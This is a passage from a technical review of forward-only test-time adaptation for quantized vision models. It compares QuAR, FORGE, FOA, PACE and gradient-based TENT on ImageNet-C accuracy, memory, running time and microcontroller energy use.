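$$\hat x = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda \left[ (x - \mu_t)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t} + \mu_s \right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

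and passes $\hat x$ to the unchanged quantizer. It limits the ratio $\sigma_s/\sigma_t$ to between 1/3 and 3, so a channel that is almost constant cannot produce an enormous correction.

In the example with four pictures, halving the values halves both the mean and the standard deviation. The full correction ($\lambda = 1$) doubles every value and restores all four codes. The half-strength correction multiplies the values by 1.5, giving −0.3, 0.45, 1.2 and 1.95. Their codes are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so it recovers one of the two lost levels.

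QuAR also corrects the final CLS token before the classifier, this time at full strength. FOA's shift is nearly the same, but QuAR matches the standard deviation as well as the mean. Every correction uses only running values available at that point in the network, so one forward pass per batch is enough.

On the 6-bit model, correcting only the final token raised accuracy from 47.7% to 51.2%, correcting only the 16 intermediate points raised it to 53.4%, and correcting both raised it to 54.35%. Most of what the intermediate corrections added to the final one came from restoring the standard deviations. When Cha and colleagues kept the final correction and restored only the means at the intermediate points, accuracy rose by 0.85 points. Restoring the standard deviations too added another 2.30.

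The correction works best directly before the quantizer, as the example would suggest. The table shows results without the final correction.

| Place of the correction | W3A3 (%) | W6A6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.4 | 47.7 |
| Before each quantizer | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| After each quantizer | 28.0 | 51.9 |
| At the output of each layer | 32.2 | 51.1 |

At 3 bits, a correction after the quantizer did slightly worse than none.

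However, restoring levels cannot be the only reason QuAR works, because it also improved the full-precision model, which has no fixed grid. That model gained 3.8 points, more than half of the 6.7-point gain at 6 bits. The corrected 8-bit model reached 60.4%, about a point more than the corrected full-precision model, even though quantization can only remove information. Much of the benefit probably comes from ordinary activation matching, which gives later layers inputs closer to those they had in training.

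### Why only the last four layers

QuAR's corrections do serious harm in earlier layers. These results are again without the final correction:

| Layers corrected | W3A3 (%) | W6A6 (%) | W8A8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 47.7 | 54.4 |
| First four | 21.0 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| Middle four | 26.3 | 43.3 | 49.9 |
| Last four | 35.3 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| All 12 | 22.5 | 31.9 | 32.6 |

Cha and colleagues point out that a correction is never perfect and that its error passes through all the remaining layers. They added small disturbances at the input of each layer and measured how much the class scores changed. Disturbances in the first four layers had about 4.4 times as large an effect as those in the last four. They also argue that later quantizers round the error again and compound it.

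The second part of this explanation does not fit the table. If later quantizers caused most of the damage, correcting the first four layers should do less harm at higher precision. Instead, the drop grew from 7.3 points at 3 bits to 15.6 at 6 bits and 17.2 at 8 bits. Correcting these early layers seems to be harmful in itself, perhaps because it removes differences between images that later layers still use. Repeating the ablation at full precision would test this directly.

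The exact number of final layers to correct matters little. At 6 bits, correcting the last three gave 52.6%, and correcting either the last four or the last seven gave 53.4%.

### Why half strength

A full correction divides by $\sigma_t$, which the software has to estimate, so any error in the estimate ends up in the activations. A weaker correction passes on less of this error but leaves more of the shift in place. Cha and colleagues derive the strength that best balances the two:

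$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{(1 - r)^2}{(1 - r)^2 + r^2 \delta^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\delta$ is the typical relative error of the estimated standard deviation. With no error the best strength is one, and it falls as the error grows.

On average, corruption reduced a channel's standard deviation to 92% of its clean value, which gives $r = 1.087$. Half strength would then be best if the typical error were about 8%. With the same error, the best strength would be 0.98 for a channel whose standard deviation had halved. The formula therefore gives the worst-affected channels almost full correction, whereas QuAR uses the same strength for every channel. A separate strength for each channel might work better.

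The running averages are probably accurate enough. When Cha and colleagues replaced them with values from an extra pass through the whole stream, accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points. The remaining error may come from real variation between batches, which averaging cannot remove. Cha and colleagues also suggest that a full correction could overwrite features of the test images that later layers use.

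On ViT-Base, the strength made little difference: accuracy at 6 bits was 54.35% at half strength and 53.5% at full strength. Other models were more sensitive. ViT-Small reached 38.3% at half strength and 35.6% at full strength. A ResNet-50 without batch normalization had 30.1% accuracy unadapted, 33.9% at quarter strength, 31.4% at half strength and 26.5% at full strength. Half strength was safe on all the models tested, but it improved that ResNet-50 by only 1.3 points, compared with 3.8 at quarter strength.

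Full strength removed 84% of the drift in code usage from the clean distribution, compared with 52% at half strength, but accuracy was lower. Code drift is therefore a poor guide for tuning the method.

### Comparison with other forward-only methods

Cha and colleagues compared QuAR with other forward-only methods on 5,000 images per corruption, resetting the model before each corruption. They ran FOA, FOZO and ZOA with two forward passes per batch.

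| Method | Passes per batch | W3A3 (%) | W4A4 (%) | W6A6 (%) | W8A8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 28.35 | 47.30 | 47.68 | 54.36 |
| FOA | 2 | 31.52 | 50.25 | 50.39 | 57.85 |
| FOZO | 2 | 31.98 | 50.09 | 49.78 | 57.74 |
| ZOA | 2 | 31.45 | 50.87 | 51.37 | 58.16 |
| NEO | 1 | 31.91 | 50.29 | 51.35 | 58.09 |
| QuAR | 1 | 35.98 | 53.58 | 54.35 | 60.44 |

Correcting intermediate activations helps most with image damage that a single shift of the final features cannot undo. On images with elastic distortion, QuAR raised the 6-bit model's accuracy from 39.3% to 55.3%, while NEO reached 44.2%. On fog, where a single shift works well, NEO was slightly ahead, with 66.7% to QuAR's 66.3%.

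Short streams with few passes favour QuAR because it does not need to search. Even with 28 candidates, FOA reached 52.3% at 6 bits in this test, two points behind QuAR. But on all 50,000 pictures per corruption, QuAR reached 54.6% at 6 bits and 60.8% at 8 bits, below the 55.8% and 63.5% that Niu and colleagues had reported for FOA with 28 candidates. PACE scored higher still in its own paper, with 58.1% and 65.0%. However, QuAR achieves most of this accuracy with one pass.

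ZOA can also overtake QuAR on a long stream. In the ten-round test by Deng and colleagues, ZOA ended at 56.3% at 6 bits. In ten shorter rounds by Cha and colleagues, QuAR stayed at about 53.9% throughout. QuAR always corrects toward the same source statistics, so it cannot improve when a corruption returns.

They chose the layers and the strength on ImageNet-C, which could have inflated the results there. However, QuAR also led on four corruptions that they had not used for tuning, with 60.8% at 6 bits against 58.9% for NEO. NEO did better on the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R, with 57.3% against 56.6% for QuAR. On clean pictures, QuAR changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

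### FORGE: restoring what folding removes

The convolutional networks on microcontrollers pose a different problem. Developers usually fold batch normalization into the preceding convolution to save computation. If a batch normalization layer has recorded mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, learned scale $\gamma$ and learned offset $\beta$, the folded convolution has the weights and offset

$$W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}\,W, \qquad b' = \beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

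Folding doesn't change the network's outputs, but it leaves the device without a separate mean and variance to replace with those of the test pictures. Rehan and colleagues found that replacing them raised the accuracy of an 8-bit network by 20.1 points before folding, but the gain was zero after folding because there was nothing left to replace.

Their method, FORGE, uses the fact that each channel of the folded convolution still has mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$ on clean training pictures. The developers record these two numbers when they fold the layer, so they need no additional pictures. In use, the software keeps a running mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$ of each channel's output $x$ and computes

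$$\hat x = \frac{x - \bar\mu}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}\,|\gamma| + \beta.$$

If a corruption multiplies a channel's clean output $y$ by a positive number $a$ and adds $d$, the channel has mean $a\beta + d$ and standard deviation $a|\gamma|$. Putting these into the formula gives back $y$ exactly, whatever $a$ and $d$ are. Neither the formula nor a shift of the final features can undo damage that affects each picture differently.

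On CIFAR-10-C, FORGE raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from 50.4% to 71.3%. Replacing the batch normalization statistics of the unfolded full-precision network gave 70.7%, so folding and quantization caused almost no loss of accuracy once FORGE had restored the statistics. On images with altered contrast, accuracy reached 79.0%, compared with 25.4% for the unadapted full-precision network. FORGE also gained 14.5 points on the 100-class CIFAR-100-C. With MobileNetV2, it gained 11.0 points on a set of small, corrupted ImageNet images from 200 classes.

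The gains do not grow steadily as precision falls:

| Weight and activation bits | Clean (%) | Corrupted, unadapted (%) | Gain from FORGE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 91.9 | 50.4 | 20.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 90.5 | 50.2 | 18.5 |
| 4 and 8 | 90.1 | 47.6 | 23.3 |
| 4 and 4 | 60.6 | 32.2 | 13.3 |

With 4-bit activations, the quantized network loses much of its accuracy even on clean images, and FORGE cannot recover this loss. Again, the number of activation bits matters much more than the number of weight bits.

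Not every layer needs correcting. Rehan and colleagues ranked the 21 layers on one set of corruptions and tested the selection on others. Correcting the best three layers gave 93% of the gain from correcting all 21. Correcting eight layers gave 19.6 points, compared with 18.4 for all 21.

FORGE can correct every layer of ResNet-20 at full strength and still gain a lot, whereas correcting every layer of ViT-Base at even half strength ruined it. This is probably because ResNet-20 was trained with batch normalization at these points, so its later layers learned to work with channels standardized across images, while ViT-Base never had such standardization. The ResNet-50 that did worse at full strength than without adaptation also had no batch normalization.

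FORGE can still reduce accuracy when the pictures are only mildly corrupted. On JPEG-compressed pictures, the full-precision network reached 69.0% without adaptation, and the 8-bit network reached 67.2% with FORGE. Rehan and colleagues added an optional check. For the first few batches, the device runs the network with and without FORGE, and it keeps FORGE only if the predictions become more confident on average. On CIFAR-10-C, this prevented all accuracy losses and kept FORGE on for 12 of 15 corruptions. On the 200-class pictures, FORGE made the predictions more accurate but less confident, so the check switched it off every time and the entire accuracy gain was lost.

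The paper's title calls the networks integer-only, but FORGE also uses floating-point arithmetic. The convolutions use 8-bit integers. At each corrected layer, the software converts the output to 32-bit floating point, corrects it, and rounds it back to 8 bits for the next convolution. This suits the ESP32-S3, the microcontroller that Rehan and colleagues used, because it has a floating-point unit. A chip without one would have to emulate these operations or use a fixed-point version of the correction. The researchers confirmed that the network's output scores on the chip exactly match those of an integer reference program, so the accuracy figures from simulation should carry over to the chip.

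*LeanTTA* (2025) also adapts quantized networks without backpropagation. It corrects each picture separately and resets afterward, so earlier pictures don't affect the result. It adapts part of the network and fuses the remaining layers. According to Rehan and colleagues, it needs batch normalization layers to adapt, which a fully folded network does not have.

### Matching more than the mean and the spread

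QuAR and FORGE treat every channel separately, so they cannot detect a change in how channels vary together. Suppose two channels usually rise and fall together on clean images, but a corruption makes one rise when the other falls. If each channel keeps the same mean and standard deviation, neither method changes anything.

In *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (2026), Ma, Kwon and colleagues describe distribution shift as a combination of three changes to a network's internal features: a movement of the mean, a change in the spread and a rotation. Their method, PEA, aligns the full covariance matrix of each intermediate layer's output and works on both transformers and convolutional networks. Cha and colleagues describe the alignment as a whitening-coloring transform, which in its standard form is

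$$\hat x = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_t) + \mu_s,$$

where $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariance matrices on clean and incoming pictures. Multiplying by $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$ is the whitening step, which removes all correlations and gives every direction the same spread. Multiplying by $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$ is the coloring step, which adds the correlations and spreads of the clean pictures.

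Matching the covariance does not guarantee the right correction for each picture. In the example with two channels, suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 on clean pictures. The corruption reverses the sign of the second channel, so the correlation becomes −0.8 and a clean picture at $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, -1)$. The transform stretches the direction in which both channels rise by a factor of 3 and shrinks the opposite direction to a third, moving the picture to $(0.33, -0.33)$. The covariance over all pictures is correct again, but this picture is still far from $(1, 1)$. Many different transformations produce the same covariance, and the unlabelled statistics are not enough to identify the one that reverses the damage.

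Using the full covariance also takes much more memory and computation. For ViT-Base, each layer needs a 768 × 768 matrix, or about 590,000 entries, whereas a per-channel correction needs 768 scales and 768 offsets. Cha and colleagues note that PEA recomputes its matrices for every batch and needs more tokens than channels to estimate them. A batch of 64 images supplies 12,608 tokens, which is enough, but a single image supplies only 197. Ma and colleagues use two forward passes per batch, compared with one for QuAR and FORGE.

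A separate method, adaptive quantile recalibration, matches each channel's whole distribution instead of only its mean and spread. Cha and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it on batches of 64. It raised the full-precision ViT-Base from 55.6% to 58.4% but reached only 51.4% at 6 bits, three points below QuAR. The comparison does not show whether matching the whole distribution is itself worse, because the method also acts at different points in the network and uses only the current batch for its estimates.

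### From simulation to integer hardware

Nobody has yet shown QuAR running on real integer kernels. Cha and colleagues simulated quantization in software when they measured accuracy, and again when they measured speed and memory on the Jetson Orin Nano. They also exported the 8-bit model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and ONNX Runtime reproduced its outputs. The export shows that ordinary operations can express the correction, but not how accurate or fast it would be on an integer accelerator.

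Part of the correction can be merged into the existing quantizers, since multiplying a channel by a constant has the same effect as changing its grid spacing. But the channels share a zero-point, so the quantizers cannot apply a different offset to each one. QuAR therefore needs an explicit multiplication and addition for every activation it corrects, and an integer version would have to do both with limited precision before the quantizer rounds the result.

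QuAR's largest gains also occur at precisions that common hardware does not support well. Cha and colleagues explain that most accelerators are built around 8-bit multiplication, so the practical formats use 8-bit activations with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, QuAR reached 60.1% and ZOA, the best competing method, reached 58.1%. QuAR's lead at 3 bits was twice as large.

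There is even less evidence about PEA on quantized models. Rehan and colleagues note that PEA does not address quantization, and its dense matrices would be harder to run in low precision than a separate scale and offset for each channel.

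## Memory, time and energy on real devices

QuAR and FORGE correct activations within one forward pass. FOA runs 28 forward passes, and TENT runs one forward and one backward pass. The number of passes largely determines the running time, but memory depends more on whether a method stores activations for a backward pass. Some methods also keep extra data between batches. The table lists these figures for one batch with ViT-Base.

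| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Keeps activations | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | No | None |
| NEO | 1 | 0 | No | One vector of 768 numbers |
| QuAR | 1 | 0 | No | About 170 kB of running statistics |
| ZOA | 2 | 0 | No | Up to 32 past parameter changes |
| FOA | 28 | 0 | No | A covariance matrix of about 42 MB |
| PACE | 28 while searching, then 1 | 0 | No | The same matrix and up to 30 past solutions |
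| TENT | 1 | 1 | Yes | Optimizer values for the normalization parameters |
| SAR | 1 or 2 | 0 to 2 | Yes | Optimizer values, as for TENT |
| CoTTA | 3 or 35 | 1 | Yes | Further copies of the model |

TENT's backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass. In each layer, passing the gradient back requires one multiplication by the weights, which is as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Computing gradients for the weights would take about as much again, but TENT skips most of that work because it updates only the normalization parameters.

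Methods that use the same number of forward passes can still differ in speed. T3A uses a single forward pass, but in tests by Niu and colleagues it took twice as long as plain inference. Cha and colleagues explain that T3A compares every image with a store of earlier ones, which takes longer as the store grows.

### Memory depends mostly on the batch size

Niu and colleagues measured peak memory in megabytes for a full-precision ViT-Base:

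| Pictures per batch | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 346 | 369 | 458 | 819 |
| FOA | – | 372 | 464 | 832 |
| TENT | 426 | 648 | 1,550 | 5,165 |
| CoTTA | 1,792 | 2,312 | 5,226 | 16,836 |

Memory use for both inference and TENT increases almost exactly linearly with batch size. Inference needs about 340 MB, roughly the size of the weights, plus 7.5 MB per image. TENT needs about 350 MB plus 75 MB per image, because it keeps each image's activations from every layer. The difference grows from 80 MB for a single image to 4,346 MB for a batch of 64.

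FOA's 28 candidates add little to its memory use because the model runs them one at a time and can reuse the same space. With 64 images, FOA needs 13 MB more than plain inference.

The paper's abstract reports a memory reduction of up to 24-fold. This compares TENT on the full-precision model (5,165 MB) with FOA on an 8-bit model (208 MB). When both run at full precision, FOA needs 832 MB, a 6.2-fold reduction. The remaining factor of four comes from quantization, which saves memory with or without adaptation.

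Niu and colleagues also calculated the 208 MB figure rather than measuring it. They divided their full-precision model's 832 MB by four and call the result an ideal estimate. Measurements on simulated quantized models cannot confirm this estimate, because the simulation stores values in floating point. Cha and colleagues' 6-bit ViT-Base used 1,601 MB in such a simulation, about twice as much as Niu and colleagues' full-precision model.

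FOA's extra 13 MB probably excludes the 42 MB covariance matrix, because the CMA-ES library works in CPU memory and these figures appear to count only GPU memory. This matters little on a desktop computer, but on a phone or small board where the CPU and GPU share memory, the matrix would add about a fifth to the 208 MB.

FOA has no entry for single pictures because it needs several to compute a standard deviation. Niu and colleagues' variant, FOA-I, processes pictures one at a time, stores their features and updates the prompt after a fixed number of pictures. It needs 352 MB when it updates every four pictures and 473 MB when it updates every 64. The 64-picture version needs more memory than TENT, which uses 426 MB for single pictures.

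### What each point of accuracy costs

Niu and colleagues also timed the methods on 50,000 images using an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card. The last column gives the extra time over the row above, divided by the extra accuracy over that row. All FOA results include the activation shift.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Seconds per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 119 | |
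| Activation shift only | 59.1 | 120 | 0.3 |
| FOA, 2 candidates | 59.6 | 255 | 270 |
| FOA, 4 candidates | 60.9 | 497 | 186 |
| FOA, 6 candidates | 62.7 | 740 | 135 |
| FOA, 28 candidates | 66.3 | 3,386 | 735 |

The activation shift adds 3.6 points and takes one extra second. Adding a search with two candidates then doubles the running time but adds only half a point. The next few candidates add more points for the time they take, but going from six to 28 takes more than 12 minutes for each point gained.

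Accuracy on Gaussian noise levels off at 15 candidates, which would take about 1,800 seconds to run. If the other corruptions behave similarly, a developer could save almost half the running time and lose little accuracy. The table of running times has no entry between six and 28 candidates, so it does not show where average accuracy levels off.

Nearly all of FOA's time goes into forward passes. Twenty-eight plain passes would take 3,332 seconds, so generating the candidates, scoring them and processing three extra tokens adds less than 2%.

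Avoiding backpropagation does not by itself make adaptation faster. TENT and FOA with two candidates both reached 59.6% accuracy, in 259 and 255 seconds respectively. SAR reached 62.7% in 517 seconds, while FOA took 740 seconds to match it. FOA's clear advantage in these comparisons is memory. FOA is also much faster than MEMO, which runs 65 forward and 64 backward passes per image and took 40,428 seconds, or more than 11 hours.

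### Saving time by stopping the search

PACE reduces running time by ending its search once the solution stops changing much. In *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Cygert and Masana timed it on all 750,000 ImageNet-C images with an RTX 4090, a newer graphics card.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Batches with adaptation (%) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
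| FOA | 65.0 | 100 | 11.6 |
| ZOA, 28 passes | 66.3 | 100 | 10.0 |
| PACE without stopping | 67.2 | 100 | 10.3 |
| PACE | 67.0 | 50.6 | 5.4 |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 61.5 | 100 | 0.7 |
| PACE, 6 candidates | 61.8 | 13.7 | 0.6 |

Pass counts predict these times well. PACE uses 28 passes on about half the batches and one on the rest, an average of 14.7. The version without stopping takes 10.3 hours, and multiplying that by 14.7/28 gives 5.4 hours, the time reported for PACE with stopping. The version with six candidates averages 1.7 passes, which explains why it is slightly faster than two-pass ZOA.

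Sójka and colleagues also list 0.01 hours for the unadapted model and 0.03 hours for TENT, which are inconsistent with the other times in the same comparison. Those times imply that one forward pass over the whole benchmark takes about 0.37 hours, so TENT should need about 0.8. To finish in 0.01 hours, the unadapted model would have to classify about 20,000 pictures a second, but the other times imply fewer than 600.

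The two times may cover one corruption instead of all 15, but even then they would be only about half as long as expected. Taken at face value, they make TENT almost 400 times as fast as FOA, whereas Niu and colleagues measured a factor of 13.

Sójka and colleagues also measured speed on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. FOA and the 28-pass version of ZOA processed 0.45 pictures a second. Once PACE had stopped searching, it processed 13 a second, about the speed expected from cutting 28 passes to one.

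At 0.45 pictures a second, a batch of 64 takes more than two minutes. In the ImageNet-C test, PACE searched on about 400 batches per corruption. If its search runs at FOA's speed on this board, that would take nearly 16 hours, and a corruption such as fog might well clear before the search finished. An outdoor camera taking one picture a second would also fall behind during the search. It could search on only some of its pictures and classify the others with the best solution so far, but the benchmark results do not show how accurate that would be.

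### Measurements on small computers

Cha and colleagues ran eleven methods, including plain inference, on a Jetson Orin Nano. The table shows the time per image relative to the same 6-bit model without adaptation.

| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| NEO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QuAR | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| FOZO, 2 passes | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| FOA, 2 passes | 2.03 | 2.06 |
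| TENT | Did not fit | 1.89 |
| EATA | Did not fit | 1.93 |
| SAR | Did not fit | 3.78 |
| SPA | Did not fit | Did not fit |

TENT was about as fast as the two-pass methods when it fit in memory. With batches of 16, TENT, EATA and SAR each used about 3,300 MB, compared with 910 MB for QuAR. With batches of 64, the forward-only methods used 1,603 to 1,751 MB, while TENT ran out of memory.

Retrying with batches of 32 made the whole board restart. The graphics processor shares memory with the operating system, so a program that uses too much can crash the whole device rather than only itself. For a camera on a pole, such a crash could be worse than a drop in accuracy. Cha and colleagues avoided further crashes by capping the memory the software could use.

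QuAR briefly needed 148 MB more memory than inference when its code wrote the corrected activations to a new location. Overwriting the old values a few images at a time reduced the extra memory to 0.17 MB and produced identical outputs.

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) similarly found that most methods that optimize a loss used a lot of memory on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin. T3A used slightly less memory than the others, and SAR used the most processor time.

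Memory measurements from a desktop graphics card do not directly show whether a method will run on a single-board computer. Murphy and colleagues could not run CoTTA on a Raspberry Pi 4B with 8 GB of memory, even with batches of eight, although Niu and colleagues measured 3,282 MB for CoTTA at that batch size. The operating system and other software also need memory, and the two implementations may differ.

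### A microcontroller and the few energy figures

Energy measurements are rare in this literature. The clearest come from Rehan and colleagues, who ran FORGE on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller and recorded the current it drew with a power profiler. The network was an 8-bit ResNet-20 that classifies 32×32-pixel images.

| | Energy per picture (mJ) | Time per picture (ms) | Average power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
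| Inference | 121.7 | 286.1 | 425 |
| Inference with FORGE | 130.0 | 308.0 | 422 |
| Difference | 8.3 | 21.9 | |

FORGE increased energy use by 6.8% and running time by 7.7%. Its statistics for all 21 layers take 6.1 KB of working memory and another 6.1 KB of permanent storage. Correcting only the three most useful layers reduces each to 0.9 KB. FORGE corrects the values in place in the network's activation buffers, which already occupy 192 KB.

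The overhead percentages depend on how fast the rest of the network runs. Rehan and colleagues used optimized convolution routines that are 9.6 times as fast as a simple implementation. With the simple one, inference would take about 2.7 seconds, and FORGE's 21.9 milliseconds would add less than 1%. On a real integer accelerator, QuAR's correction could add more than the 7% measured in simulation, because the accelerator would speed up the model's multiplications but might not speed up the correction.

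On this chip, a search with twenty-eight forward passes would take about eight seconds and 3.4 joules per picture, compared with 0.13 joules for FORGE. FORGE's optional check, which compares the network with and without the correction, doubles the number of passes while it runs. Rehan and colleagues have not yet measured its energy use.

The chip drew almost the same power with and without adaptation, so its energy use was nearly proportional to its running time. If that also holds on larger devices, FOA with 28 candidates would use about 28 times as much energy as plain inference. This estimate is rough because a graphics processor's power draw varies with its workload.

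Cha and colleagues leave energy measurements on integer hardware to future work. Vivian White and Evan Shelhamer have started to compare the energy efficiency of adaptation methods in a benchmark called Green TTA. It appears in the workshop volume *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts*, edited by Ezeani, Friday and colleagues (2026).

### Gradient methods that need less memory

TENT on a vision transformer can use much less memory without changing its updates. Its loss averages the entropies of the pictures in a batch, and the transformer processes each picture separately. The gradient for 64 pictures is therefore the average of the gradients for four groups of 16. The software can process one group at a time, average the gradients and update the parameters once. By Niu and colleagues' measurements, this would reduce peak memory from 5,165 MB to about 1,550 MB.

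Smaller batches need not take much longer per image, although they often use a graphics processor less efficiently. On the Orin Nano, Cha and colleagues found that the time per image with batches of 16 was within 3.9% of the time with batches of 64. TENT could process one image at a time in about 426 MB of memory, 1.2 times as much as inference.

This greatly weakens the memory argument for forward-only adaptation of full-precision transformers. But the trick does not help on a device whose software cannot run a backward pass. It also does not carry over directly to losses that use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, or to networks that normalize across pictures.

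Another standard technique, gradient checkpointing, saves memory by storing the activations of only a few layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass. The recomputation adds up to about one forward pass.

Researchers have also designed adaptation methods specifically to save memory. MECTA (Junyuan Hong and colleagues, 2023) stores activations for fewer channels and trains layers only when needed. EcoTTA (Junha Song and colleagues, 2023) freezes the original network and trains small networks attached to it. SURGEON (2025) decides during adaptation which activations to keep in each layer. These savings are not always enough for a small board. SURGEON was the other method that Murphy and colleagues could not run on their Raspberry Pi.

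TinyTTA, which Hong Jia and colleagues published in 2024, runs gradient-based adaptation even on a microcontroller. It adds early exits, small classifiers partway through the network, to avoid backpropagating through the whole network at once. According to Rehan and colleagues, it works with single images, but developers must train the exits beforehand and keep the normalization layers they would usually fold into the convolutions. Jia and colleagues did not report its energy use.

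The 256 KB training engine that Rehan and colleagues cite can train quantized networks on a microcontroller by rescaling the gradients to suit the quantized weights.

A device can also split the work between two processors. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) combines a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L, an inference chip rated at about 13 trillion operations per second and 1.5 watts. The chip runs the frozen network, and the Raspberry Pi trains only the classifier head. Backpropagation stops at the head, so the software needs to store each picture's final features but no activations from earlier layers. This is ordinary fine-tuning rather than test-time adaptation, and adapting to unlabeled camera images would require a different loss.

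## Accuracy against gradient-based adaptation

Some devices can run backpropagation if their developers accept smaller batches, slower adaptation or extra engineering. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy a forward-only method would lose. Most direct comparisons don't measure that loss well because the methods differ in several ways at once. TENT uses gradients to adjust normalization parameters and minimize entropy, while FOA uses CMA-ES to adjust a prompt, with a fitness function that includes source statistics as well as entropy. If FOA does better, any of these three differences could be the reason.

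### Separating the optimizer from the objective

Niu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of optimizer, parameters and objective on ImageNet-C with ViT-Base, without the final activation shift. One of these combinations is TENT.

| Numbers adapted | Objective | Gradient descent (%) | CMA-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization parameters | Entropy | 59.6 | 0.1 |
| Normalization parameters | Entropy and statistics | 70.5 | 0.1 |
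| Prompt | Entropy | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| Prompt | Entropy and statistics | 64.6 | 65.4 |

With the full objective, CMA-ES found prompts at least as good as those from gradient descent, but it needed 28 forward passes per batch, while gradient descent needs one forward and one backward pass. With only two candidates, CMA-ES would probably have done much worse than gradient descent, since FOA reached just 59.6% with two candidates even when it used the activation shift.

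The lack of gradients reduces accuracy when the normalization parameters are adapted. Gradient descent gained another 5.9 points by adapting them instead of the prompt, while CMA-ES reduced the model to guessing when it adapted them. A search without gradients therefore loses little accuracy in a small space but can't move to a large one, and the best corrections seem to lie outside the prompt's space. PACE's subspace search recovers some of this loss, scoring 1.1 points higher than FOA in the same test.

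Two other models show the same pattern on images with Gaussian noise. When Niu and colleagues used gradients to adapt the normalization parameters with FOA's objective, VisionMamba reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 49.6% with FOA itself, and ResNet-50 reached 33.6%, compared with 22.6%.

Niu and colleagues weighted the objective differently in the two columns. For gradient descent, they divided the entropy by the batch size of 64 and raised the weight of the statistics from 0.4 to 30. Taken literally, this makes the statistics count 4,800 times as much relative to the entropy. They chose both settings to give the two terms similar magnitudes, but both cannot do so if the distance is measured the same way, so the two programs probably compute it on different scales. The 0.8-point difference between the optimizers could easily come from this weighting. The 5.9-point difference between prompt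 and normalization parameters is not affected by the change in weighting, because both results come from gradient descent with the same weights.

The experiments also make it possible to go from TENT to FOA one change at a time:

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 59.6 | |
| Add source statistics to the objective | 70.5 | +10.9 |
| Adapt a prompt instead of normalization parameters | 64.6 | −5.9 |
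| Replace gradient descent with CMA-ES | 65.4 | +0.8 |
| Shift the final features | 66.3 | +0.9 |

The effect of each change depends on the order in which they are made. For example, with entropy alone, switching to a prompt lowers accuracy by 8.9 points instead of 5.9. Adding the statistics gives the largest gain in every order that introduces the prompt before CMA-ES. If CMA-ES comes first, accuracy falls to 0.1% and only the switch to a prompt can restore it. FOA beats TENT mainly because the statistics provide better information about what the activations should look like, and gradient methods can use them too.

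TENT's disadvantage is partly by design, since it is meant for users who have the model but no source data. When a few dozen clean images are available, the natural comparison for FOA is the gradient method that reached 70.5%. The later papers on FOZO, PACE and QuAR omit that method from their main comparisons and use gradient methods without source statistics, such as TENT, SAR and EATA. When a forward-only method does better in those comparisons, its advantage may come from the source statistics.

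### The collapse on fog

FOA's best-known result is its 66.3% average accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 59.6% for TENT. Most of that difference comes from one corruption, fog, on which TENT's accuracy fell to 2.3% while FOA reached 73.4%. CoTTA failed similarly on altered contrast, with 9.7% accuracy. The table recalculates the averages without these two corruptions.

| Method | All 15 (%) | Without fog (%) | Without contrast (%) | Without either (%) |
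|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| TENT | 59.6 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.7 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| SAR | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| FOA | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.6 |

Without fog, FOA's lead over TENT shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.0. FOA still beats TENT on all the other 14 corruptions except motion blur and zoom blur. CoTTA beats FOA on six corruptions, including all three kinds of noise.

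There is a good case for including TENT's collapse in the average. An outdoor camera has to work on foggy days, and nobody is there to notice that the labels are wrong. Checking the model's confidence wouldn't reveal the errors either, because TENT made the model almost certain of its wrong answers. If anything, the average understates the problem, since a camera that is useless in fog lowers it by only about four points.

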